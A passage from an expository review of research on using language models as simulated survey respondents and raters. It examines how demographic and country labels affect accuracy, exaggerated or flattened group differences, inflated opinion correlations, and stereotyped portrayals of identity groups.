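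Another possible explanation is the request for probabilities, which lets the model give a probability such as 70% where the earlier prompt made it choose one answer. But Chen and colleagues asked for both single answers and probabilities, and their models overstated the influence of group membership either way. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

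### When ignoring the groups works better

A simulated gap between groups can be so wide that giving every group the same answer would be more accurate. Suppose that two groups of equal size really differ by g points, and that a simulation gets the overall average right. Assigning that average to both groups leaves each off by g/2. If the simulated gap is k times the real one, each group is off by |k − 1| × g/2. The simulation is therefore less accurate than the average whenever k is more than 2, and Chen and colleagues found gaps two to four times too wide.

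Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, made this comparison with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada, grouping people by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Overall, the models' answers were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average. Their accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, which fits Pew's finding on Black adults.

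Ratto's models exaggerated the gaps between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, but they erased differences in access to services and other parts of daily experience.

*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. Together, the two studies show that models do not consistently exaggerate differences in attitudes and flatten differences in experiences. The evidence for exaggeration is strongest for political identity in the United States, though THESEUS is an exception even there.

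One reason for the variation is that a profile affects some answers much more than others. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measures how much each fact in a profile contributed to GPT-5-mini's answers to questions from the European Social Survey, in units of the variance among real people. On whether immigrants make the country a better place, the most influential fact was how much the person valued understanding different people, which contributed 0.095. On interest in politics, no fact contributed more than 0.007.

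### Opinions tied too tightly together

Political scientists use the word *constraint* for the degree to which a person's opinions on different subjects go together. When constraint is high, someone's view on gun control predicts their views on abortion and taxes. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave 28 models demographic profiles and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey.

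They first calculated a polychoric correlation for each of the 1,326 pairs of the 52 questions. This measure extends the tetrachoric correlation that Argyle and colleagues used for votes to questions with more than two ordered options, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The correlations form a table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each question.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of all the answers that varies most across respondents. The first measure of constraint is the share of the total variance along this first component. If every pair of k questions has the same positive correlation r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For 52 questions, the share would be about 12% if r were 0.1 and 41% if r were 0.4. A high share means that most disagreement runs along a single line, for instance from left to right.

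The second measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the matrix, a single number calculated from all the correlations. The determinant is 1 when no answers are correlated, falls as dependence increases, and reaches 0 when the answer to one question follows exactly from the others. For two questions it is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.2 gives 0.96 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.36. Unlike the first component's share, effective dependence also captures correlations between questions unrelated to the main line of disagreement.

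The human figures are uncertain because the survey covers only a sample of Americans and some answers are missing. To estimate a range for each figure, Barrie and Cerina repeatedly resampled the respondents and filled in the missing answers in several plausible ways. Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated data than in the human data.

They then held the profile traits constant, so the remaining correlations reflected differences between people with the same traits. This reduced constraint far more in the models than in people. Real people who share demographic traits still have correlated opinions, whereas the models' opinions were correlated largely because of the profile.

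Exaggerated gaps would produce this pattern. In a simple example, two equal-sized parties answer two yes-or-no questions, each with 50% support overall, and party is the only thing connecting the answers. The correlation between the answers then equals the party gap on one question multiplied by the party gap on the other. With gaps of 20 points it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and with gaps of 80 points it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Gaps that are four times too wide therefore make the correlation sixteen times too strong, and holding party constant reduces it to zero.

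Finally, Barrie and Cerina measured how much the simulated answers varied along each component of the human data. Too much of the variation fell along the first component, and much of the secondary structure was missing. The secondary components describe disagreements that cut across the main one, such as those between people who agree about taxes but not about religion. A silicon sample would therefore contain too few voters with mixed views.

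*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) examines data in which a model writes several answers in one text, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. Across 171 pairs of opinion questions, the median correlation was 0.127 among real people, 0.476 for Claude Opus 5, and between 0.641 and 0.696 for three openly available models. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the four, came closest to the human median, but its own was still almost four times as high.

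A regression on such data would make attitudes appear to predict one another far better than they do. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents overstated the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it. Regressions on the simulated data also gave too little weight to people's social networks, which accounted for most of the association in the human data. The 2026 paper recommends counting it as a failure when relationships between variables are cleaner in the simulated data than in the human data.

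Some relationships come out too weak instead. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), one question offers a choice between gambles of a kind that people often answer inconsistently. People's answers correlated with their skill with numbers at about 0.28, but for an OpenAI model given demographic profiles, the correlation was only about 0.11. Demographic profiles don't state how good a person is with numbers, so the model had less information for reproducing this link than for one between two partisan opinions.

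### Correlations across groups

Williams and colleagues examined a different kind of correlation, between group averages. They drew 500 answers to each question for each of ten groups from Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The specially trained versions had learned from Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as one for Germans.

The researchers computed each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale, which gave ten averages per question. For every pair of questions, they correlated the ten averages for one with the ten for the other. Finally, they correlated the list of simulated correlations with the list of real ones.

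| | Match with the real pattern | Typical error of a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Training on the group's own text | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Real averages, shuffled among groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the real survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The last two rows give the floor and the ceiling. Although the correlations are based on only ten groups, two halves of the real survey agreed almost perfectly, so chance in the human data can't explain the poor scores. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the match rose to 0.240 for profiles and fell to −0.018 for the trained versions.

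The two methods also made opposite errors in how much answers varied within groups. Without a profile, the model's answers already varied less than people's, and adding profiles reduced the variation further. The trained versions often showed more disagreement within a group than really exists, although not for liberals and conservatives.

This result is compatible with the excessive constraint that Barrie and Cerina found. They measured how strongly opinions go together across respondents, whereas Williams and colleagues measured whether the right questions go together across groups. A model can link opinions too strongly and also link the wrong ones. The evidence from Williams and colleagues is narrower, however, because it comes from one small model that answered only in English.

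### Pilots and early exploration

Defenders of simulated polls often propose a modest role for them. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) mentions using them to test questionnaires before a survey and to help with early research design. Morris and Leff accept simulated data as a supplement or a pilot for polls on well-established political topics, if subgroups don't matter much. Morris also suggests using it to check code for bugs, where false answers are harmless if they have the right format.

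This is a sensible defence, because a real survey follows and can correct the pilot's mistakes, but it fails if the pilot leads the researcher to leave something out of that survey. A pilot of the zoning question with GPT-4o-mini would have given no sign that 29% of people have no opinion, which is something a pilot should reveal. The researcher might then drop the "don't know" option, or fail to notice that the question needs a clearer explanation.

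Questions that let people choose several answers are even riskier. In the test by Morris and Leff, GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of the 77 options on such questions, including one that 40% of the real respondents chose. A researcher who used the pilot to shorten the list would have removed that option.

Exaggerated correlations can make a bad questionnaire look good. Researchers often add up the answers to several questions to measure one attitude, and use Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions belong together. For k questions with an average correlation r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), and many researchers want at least 0.7. Five questions with the median human correlation of 0.127 have an alpha of 0.42, which is too low. With Claude Opus 5's median of 0.476, the same five questions would pass with an alpha of 0.82.

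Exploration often means looking for groups that react differently, and political campaigns are drawn to simulations for the same reason. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes simulated focus groups with hundreds or thousands of voters of different ages, ethnicities, regions and religions. Chen and colleagues counted how often a simulation invented a division between groups, meaning a gap of at least 25 points between segments where real people differed by 10 or less. On the World Values Survey, this happened in up to 41% of cases. A follow-up survey would expose an invented division, though some interviews would be wasted. It would not reveal a real division that the simulation had missed unless the researcher still thought to ask about it.

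## Raters and survey-takers: what a demographic label adds

The wide gaps in simulated American polls mostly concern politics, where party is a good guide to real people's answers. Researchers also use profiles for questions where party, age or race is a much weaker guide, such as whether an online comment is rude. Even a perfect simulator would predict these answers only slightly better with a profile, because real people who share one still give very different answers.

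### The most that a profile could tell

Statisticians express this limit as *variance explained*, or R², which extends eta-squared from a single grouping to several facts about a person. A regression predicts each person's answer from facts such as age, gender and race, and R² is the share of the variance in the real answers that these predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the profile doesn't help predict answers, and an R² of 1 means people with the same profile always give the same answer.

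Suppose a simulator had the exact average answer for every profile. Its best guess for each person would be their profile's average, and these guesses would correlate at √R² with the real answers. The typical error would be √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the overall average for everyone. With an R² of 0.10, the correlation is 0.32 and the error is only 5% smaller. With an R² of 0.72, the correlation is 0.85 and the error is 47% smaller.

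This ceiling applies to guesses about individuals. A simulator can still get group averages exactly right, but a low R² means the real gap between those averages is small. For two groups of equal size, R² is (g/2)²/s², where g is the gap and s is the standard deviation of all the answers. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, an R² of 0.014 corresponds to a gap of 0.24 points. A simulation that produced a one-point gap would exaggerate the real one about fourfold.

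### Ratings of rude, polite and ironic text

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this ceiling for ten collections of human ratings, mostly of social media posts. Their regression gave each text its own average to separate differences between raters from differences between texts. For comparison, they calculated how well a profile explains Americans' votes in 2012. Some of the results are below.

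| What people rated or chose | Explained by the rater's profile | Explained by the text | Explained by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Irony in online replies | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of comments from several sites | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
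| Presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

Across the ten collections, the profile explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure came from profiles that included attitudes and habits, such as whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem. Even there, single labels contributed very little. Leaving gender out of the regression lowered the share by 0.4 percentage points, and leaving out race lowered it by 2.4.

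These figures describe people, so better models will not raise them. They are not exact limits, though, because the regression adds up the effect of each fact separately and would miss, for example, an effect of age that exists only among women. Hu and Collier therefore call it a weak baseline. More relevant facts about each rater could also raise the share explained, but some of the unexplained part is probably inconsistency, which no profile could predict.

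Hu and Collier had six large models predict 600 individual ratings from each of four collections, with and without the rater's profile. On average, the profile changed the R² of the predictions by between −0.02 and +0.06. GPT-4, the best model overall, did slightly worse with the profile on three of the four collections. The profile reduced the average error on the three collections with graded ratings, but only by 0.05 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. The models were released in 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

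The largest gain is hard to attribute to the profiles' content. Adding the raters' profiles raised Llama-2-70b's R² on tweet toxicity from 0.17 to 0.40, although the profiles explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample. The model had not been instruction-tuned, and the extra text may simply have helped it handle the task.

Hu and Collier sorted texts by how often raters disagreed and how far apart their ratings were, to find out when profiles help most. Profiles helped most when raters disagreed often but only slightly, as with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A profile can shift a prediction from 3 to 4 but seldom from 0 to 4, which some texts with wider disagreement would require. Where nearly all raters agreed, the model could predict the common answer without a profile.

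They then tested the models on 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies. Profiles explain the answers to some of these questions much better than others. The better a regression on the profile predicted people's answers, the better the models did. One of the best, Tulu-2-dpo-70b, captured 81% of the variance that the regression explained, without any training examples from the survey. When the regression explained less than 10%, however, even the best models made little use of the profile. A researcher who already has some human answers can therefore run the regression first to check, with little effort, whether the profiles contain much information a simulation could use.

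Newer models with much longer profiles also stay below the ceiling. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. These facts explained 19% of the variance in the real answers to 15 questions, which limits the correlation between a model's answers and individuals' answers to about 0.44. Gemini reached 0.28 and GPT-5-mini 0.26. Both models' answers also depended far too heavily on the profiles. The facts produced about three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's.

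### The same question with and without a label

The simplest way to find out what a label adds is to ask a model each question with and without it. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of more than 2,300 Americans. Each profile gave up to eight facts: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

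| Answers matching the real person's | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |

Neither difference between the two prompts was statistically significant. A second score, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell slightly for Llama and stayed the same for Qwen. Results on most individual questions hardly changed, but a few changed a lot. For example, the profile increased the number of exact matches for both models on the question about confidence in the United Nations.

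The largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups. For farm owners, the profile raised Qwen's accuracy from 33.6% to 39.5% and lowered Llama's from 41.1% to 38.7%. But the sample contained only four farm owners, who could give at most 124 answers in total. With so few answers, an accuracy of about 40% has a standard error of more than 4 points, even if we treat the answers as independent. These shifts aren't reliable evidence about farmers, and a researcher who looked only at the overall score would miss them.

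Qwen's default answers were closer to those of white Americans than to those of Black Americans. Without any information about the respondent, it matched 40.3% of white Americans' answers and 35.2% of Black Americans'. With the profile, it matched 40.7% and 36.8%, which narrowed the gap by only about a quarter. Both models are small, and the Llama model dates from 2023, so stronger models might make better use of the same profiles.

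Labels can also make a simulated population more varied. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) compares the distributions of simulated and human scores on a personality test. Three large open models came much closer to the human distribution with a set of personas than without one. Making the models' word choice more random also helped, but much less. This result is compatible with the lack of improvement on the World Values Survey, because a simulated population can have a realistic overall distribution without each person giving the right answer.

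*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) suggests why results on labels are so mixed. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, an instruction-tuned model probably gives that answer by default, and a profile can only lead it away from that answer. If people disagree, a profile can help by moving the model off its default, but it has to contain facts that account for the disagreement. The paper cites earlier work by Hwang and colleagues, in which pairs of people with the same basic demographics had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simulated respondent that answered exactly like another real member of the group would therefore also score only about 0.5.

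### Raters from six real groups

A demographic label could move a model's answers toward those of the group it names without changing overall accuracy. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested this using human raters who were Black, Hispanic or white and either under 36 or over 38. The raters had judged the sentiment of film reviews and answered common-sense questions. Three models did the same tasks, first without a profile and then with each of 12 profiles, such as a 25-year-old white man. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of the matching human group.

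No model improved significantly when given a demographic profile. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium changed little, while Qwen3-32B sometimes became much worse. With the profile of a young Black woman, for example, its score on film reviews fell by 9.2 points. Sometimes the profile that best matched a group's answers described a different group.

The 12 profiles also produced nearly identical answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all raters agree, was between 0.93 and 0.98 for GPT-OSS and Mistral, and between 0.84 and 0.88 for Qwen3. This need not be a failure, because it is usually clear whether a film review is favourable, and people from different groups should mostly agree too. Such tasks leave little room for a label to improve the answers, so they can't show whether it would help where the groups differ.

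Hate speech leaves more room for disagreement, and the results varied by model. Mistral's ratings of 500 posts became significantly more accurate under 11 of 21 single-trait profiles, while Qwen3's became significantly less accurate under 16. But the dataset doesn't record who gave the human ratings, so the gains are not evidence that Mistral imitated a group. Its most helpful profiles included "atheist" and "not lonely", which have no obvious connection to hate speech. All three models tended to rate posts as more hateful than people did, and the most accurate profiles reduced this tendency. As with Llama-2-70b and the tweets, a profile can improve a model's answers by correcting a general fault.

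Political labels had the strongest effect. Agreement among Mistral's left-wing, centrist and right-wing profiles was 0.57, compared with at least 0.83 for every other type of trait. This fits the polling evidence that models react more strongly to politics than to most other facts about a person.

### Pairs of groups known to differ

Film reviews are a poor test because the human groups may hardly differ. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, avoided this problem by starting from disagreements in human data. Their three data sets cover political and social opinions, moral dilemmas about whom to save, and how appealing people find websites. The method has four steps:

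1. Define groups by up to four facts, such as age, education, income and religiosity.
2. For each pair of groups, measure the distance between their distributions of answers to each question, and average these distances.
3. Select pairs that are far apart, write a profile for each group, and measure the distance between the simulated groups in the same way.
4. Calculate the correlation between the human distances and the simulated ones.

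The correlation would be close to 1 if the simulated groups differed most where the real ones do. The highest result was 0.30, from the small model Qwen3-8B-Base on political and social opinions. Llama-3.2-90B scored −0.26 on the same questions. On moral dilemmas, the six models scored between −0.30 and 0.09. GPT-4o had the lowest score, −0.37 on websites, which means that its simulated groups tended to differ less where the real groups differed more.

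The correlations show that the models put the large and small gaps between the wrong groups, much as simulations of marketing segments often pick the wrong group as the one with the strongest views. They don't establish Bhattacharyya and colleagues' conclusion that models make very different groups answer alike, because a simulation that halved or doubled every gap would still have a correlation of 1.

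The selection of pairs also makes the test harder. When all the human distances are large, they differ less from one another, which tends to weaken any correlation. Groups defined by four facts can also be small, so some of the pairs that look furthest apart will be there by chance. Comparing two halves of the human data would show how high a score is possible. But chance and selection should pull scores toward zero, so they don't readily explain results as low as −0.37.

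### The name of a country

The best evidence that a label helps comes from country names. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang of the London School of Economics simulated 685 respondents in each of the 30 countries of the European Social Survey. When the profile gave only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone gave the same result.

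This is partly because the test is about differences between countries, and country is the only label that directly distinguishes them. Every country has men and women of all ages, so a profile without the country's name produces the same prompt for a 40-year-old woman in Finland as for one in Bulgaria. The two countries' averages could then differ only because of their mix of ages and genders.

Country is also more informative about real people. In Suchecki and Florès's analysis, it accounted for about 6% of the variance in people's answers, about the same as nine facts about their demographics and circumstances combined, including age, gender, education and how they felt about their income.

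Averaging makes this modest share much easier to see. If country explains 6% of the variance among individuals, averaging 685 people shrinks the other 94% to 0.94/685, or about 0.14% of the original variance. The differences between countries remain at 6%, more than 40 times as large. A label that predicts individuals poorly can therefore rank countries well. Within countries, even with a full profile, the simulated answers had a correlation of only about 0.03 with those of the real individuals, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21.

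Training text probably helps too. The model's country rankings were most accurate for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80. Wang suggests that the model reproduces what people publicly say about a country, which would explain why its rankings were less accurate for how safe residents feel after dark. Public comparisons of 40-year-olds with 50-year-olds on such subjects are presumably much rarer. The experiment can't distinguish accurate knowledge of a country from a stereotype that happens to be right.

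The model responded to the particular country named. On questions where a higher number means more of something, a full profile scored 0.56 with the right country, 0.40 with no country and 0.34 with a wrong one. The score with no country was well above zero because the other facts in the profile partly revealed the country. A simple program could identify it from those facts 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

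On some questions, adding the country's name made the ranking worse. The model ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on 10 of these the numbers ran opposite to the wording (for example, a higher number meant less agreement). The prompt gave most scales only as a range of numbers. When Wang described the two ends in words, adding the country's name improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. Much of what looked like missing information about countries therefore came from misreading the scale.

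Even when the countries were in the right order, the gaps between them were far too small. The simulated averages had only 22% of the real spread when the profile gave name, gender and age, and 28% with the full profile. Simulations of American parties usually make the opposite error and exaggerate the gaps. The narrowing may be specific to the small model used, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, the variance explained by country, as a share of the total variance in people's answers, was 6.0% for people, 8.7% for Gemini and 3.7% for GPT-5-mini.

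Wang also compared the simulation with averaging the other countries in the same region, which needs no language model. The regional average ranked countries with a median correlation of 0.55, about the same as the simulation given only the country's name. It was much better at estimating the actual averages, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the simulation given a full profile, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. A country label is therefore most useful where nobody has surveyed the neighbouring countries, though researchers there also have the least data for checking the result.

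## Identity groups speaking for themselves: stereotype and sameness

A simulated blind respondent can give the same answer to a survey question about immigration as real blind people, yet explain it in a way that none of them would. This difference doesn't show up in survey percentages, so researchers have to ask open questions and compare the model's text with what members of the group write themselves.

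Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025.

### Members, outsiders and models

The study covered 16 American identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations and three groups defined by disability or its absence. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as if they belonged to the group. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, gave 100 answers each to the same questions. The models were instructed to "Speak from the perspective of" a member of the group, such as a Black woman, "living in America".

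One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two others asked for political opinions on the subjects where a large 2022 survey had found the biggest differences between the groups. For race, these subjects were healthcare and criminal justice. Some groups also did rating and rewriting tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

Wang and colleagues first deleted words like "woman" and "Black person", so that two texts couldn't match just because they named the same group. They then measured how far the models' answers were from those of members and outsiders, in three ways:

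- **Wording.** The Jaccard distance is the share of all the words and two-word phrases in a pair of texts that appear in only one of them.
- **Meaning.** A separate program, Sentence-BERT, turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
- **Position.** Each answer received a score from 1 to 5, for instance for how liberal it was.

Each method gave two measures. For wording and meaning, these were the average distance over all pairs of answers and the distance from each model answer to the nearest human one. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per question. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to outsiders than to members, for the groups where this happened most.

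| | Life in America | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | – | 26 of 48 |

One of GPT-4's answers illustrates this misportrayal. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, the model mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which a sighted person imagining blindness might well think of first. The effect did not appear on the rating and rewriting tasks, because the identity hardly changed the answers.

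The six measures all use the same answers, so the count of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's being closer to outsiders also means little if outsiders and members give similar answers, and in many cases Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The difference was clearer for Black people and Black women, who are not in the table.

Some of the human participants seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers about life in America and estimated how many in each set came from a language model. The estimates were higher for outsiders than for members in the case of women (8 and 0) and non-binary people (6 and 2), but higher for members than for outsiders in the case of men (5 and 0) and Millennials (7 and 4). The suspected answers stayed in the data, and they would make whichever human set had more of them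 look more like the models' answers.

That matches the results for all four groups, since women and non-binary people are in the table and men and Millennials aren't. It may be a coincidence, because the labels are guesses and a few chatbot answers would barely move an average over all pairs. Those answers could distort the nearest-answer measures much more, because a single one can be the closest match for dozens of model answers.

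### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues argue that misportrayal follows from the way models learn:

1. Most text online doesn't state its author's race, gender or disability.
2. Text that does name such a group is often about the group, and outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written it.
3. A model that receives the group's name continues with the kind of text in which that name usually appears.
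4. The persona will therefore sound like an outsider's idea of the group.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that outsiders wrote more of this text than members did. If both wrote equal amounts, the personas should land about halfway between them. Whether outsiders wrote more surely depends on the group. Members also name their own group, as in a forum post that begins "As a blind person, I". Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race while others do, and that other people often discuss non-binary and blind people. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is based on a count of who wrote the training text.

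The third step is easier to test. Texts often carry their author's name, so a prompt with the name "Darnell Pierre" should lead a model to draw on more text by Black men than a prompt with "a Black man" does. Wang and colleagues tried two names for each of four groups. Names usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real group members, though a gap remained and there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and women.

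This supports the explanation, but the prompts with names also told the model to "speak exactly like" the person, whereas the prompts with labels asked for a perspective. In a separate check that used only labels, a similar change of wording noticeably altered GPT-3.5's answers, so the names may not explain the whole effect for that model. Names also can't help with blind and non-binary people, the two groups that the models misportrayed on both kinds of question and that are hardest to recruit for surveys, because a name doesn't show that someone belongs to either group.

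Wang and colleagues also raise an objection that better accuracy would not remove. They point to a history of outsiders speaking for others, such as studies in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people. Similarly, autistic people's wish for accommodation and less stigma has lost out to the medical treatment that relatives and carers may prefer. Wang and colleagues argue that the truth of an answer about what it is like to belong to a group depends partly on the speaker's position. If so, even a perfect imitation would be the wrong kind of evidence for such questions.

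The objection is weaker for political opinions, where identity influences the answer without making it true. A pollster who only wants to forecast a percentage could reasonably ignore the objection. Wang and colleagues themselves accept some uses, including running pilot studies and labelling data that would be too expensive to label by hand.

### Why the answers come out alike

The four models' answers also varied less than those of real members, for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible scores. The scoring may partly explain this. People scored their own answers, while GPT-3.5 scored the models' answers after seeing examples of a 1, a 3 and a 5, which could have made 2s and 4s rarer. But the embeddings, which don't depend on these scores, also varied less.

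The models' answers about being non-binary repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Real non-binary people disagreed about pronouns. One used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

Wang and colleagues trace this flattening to the training objective, cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for producing the likelier text and so discourages a wide range of answers. This premise is doubtful. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of texts continue with answer A and 30% with answer B, and that the model gives A a probability q. Its average loss is

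−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. At that point the loss is 0.61. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high. The objective therefore punishes a model for ignoring the minority answer.

A real model can fall short of this ideal, but instruction tuning is the more likely cause of the flat answers. Wang and colleagues suspect it for the two GPT models, whose answers were especially flat. All four models had some further training after the first stage, so the study can't separate the two causes.

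They tried to increase variety by raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, it began to produce gibberish. It matched people in the share of unusual words and phrases only at this setting, because gibberish is unusual. It still fell short on the other three measures of variety.

### Which groups look most alike

There is reason to expect flattening to affect some groups more than others. Psychologists have found that people tend to see low-status groups as more uniform than high-status ones, and members of low-status groups often see their own group this way too. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for the same bias in ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

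They asked for 30-word texts in 13 formats, such as a biography or a horror story, about men and women from four ethnic groups. They collected 500 texts for each combination, or 52,000 in total. They then turned each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair written from the same prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.

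Texts about African Americans were on average 0.33 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04. A gap of 0.33 is modest. It means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time.

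One possible reason the texts about minorities were more alike is that ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often in them. Lee and colleagues found that this explained part of the difference, but texts about minorities were still more alike among those about hardship and among those about other topics. They suggest that the training data contain less text about minorities, or describe them through fewer traits, but did not test either idea.

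One weakness of the method is that the embeddings come from a language model, which may place texts about some groups closer together than a human reader would. Lee and colleagues got the same ranking of White Americans and minorities with six alternative embedding models, but all six came from the same family. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the bias without an embedding model and found it much less stable. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) returned to sentence similarity with six models and found the bias again, so the finding has been more consistent across models than across measures.

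These studies include no human writing, so they can't show how varied the texts should be. Wang and colleagues did compare generated texts with human writing, and in their data the generated texts were too uniform even for the groups with the highest status.

### Identity as the reason for an answer

Some researchers prompt a model with a list of races and ages in the hope of getting a wide range of reactions, for instance to a new product, and don't intend to represent any group. Wang and colleagues object that this *essentialises* identity, which means treating it as a fixed inner nature that makes people think differently. They argue that such prompts present identity as the cause of different answers, that this strengthens the belief in deep differences between groups, and that other profiles would provide just as much range without the harm.

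They tested the claim about range with three questions, including one about possible harms from an app that rents out other people's personalities. For each type of profile, they collected 99 answers and measured how wide a range the answers covered. The alternatives to demographic labels were political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and short descriptions of random people, such as someone who likes chicken and rice and has a cat named George. All four models could reach their widest range without demographic labels. The random descriptions gave the widest range on three of the models, and star signs and personality types did well on Wizard Vicuna.

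Some of that extra range is worthless, though, because the models often repeated details from the random descriptions. An answer about therapy chatbots could count as different just because it mentioned a cat. This repetition inflated at least one of the measures.

The claim that identity prompts present identity as a cause is too general. A pollster who reports results by race isn't saying that race produces opinions, and a profile with twenty facts doesn't emphasize any one of them. But a one-line label is the only thing that distinguishes one simulated group from another, so every systematic difference between their answers has to come from it. The models also emphasized these differences more than people did, including outsiders imitating the groups. GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man. This exaggeration in open-ended answers resembles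 the exaggerated gaps between groups in simulated polls.

Wang and colleagues rely on earlier writing on essentialism for the claim that reading such answers strengthens belief in deep group differences. Their experiments don't test it.

### Two ways to measure a stereotype

Two earlier methods show how a group label can dominate a text. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender, from prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that set each group apart from a default. Linguists call a category *marked* when speakers name it explicitly and *unmarked* when they take it for granted, as American English speakers usually do with White and male.

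The method compares the odds of a word appearing in two sets of texts. Suppose "heritage" makes up 40 of 10,000 words in one group's descriptions and 5 of 10,000 in descriptions of White personas. The odds are about eight times as high in the first set, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.08. Its standard error is roughly √(1/40 + 1/5) = 0.47, so the result is 4.4 standard errors from zero. A word counts as marked if this number is above 1.96. The full method also corrects for how common the word is across all the texts. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word must exceed the threshold in comparisons with both White personas and men.

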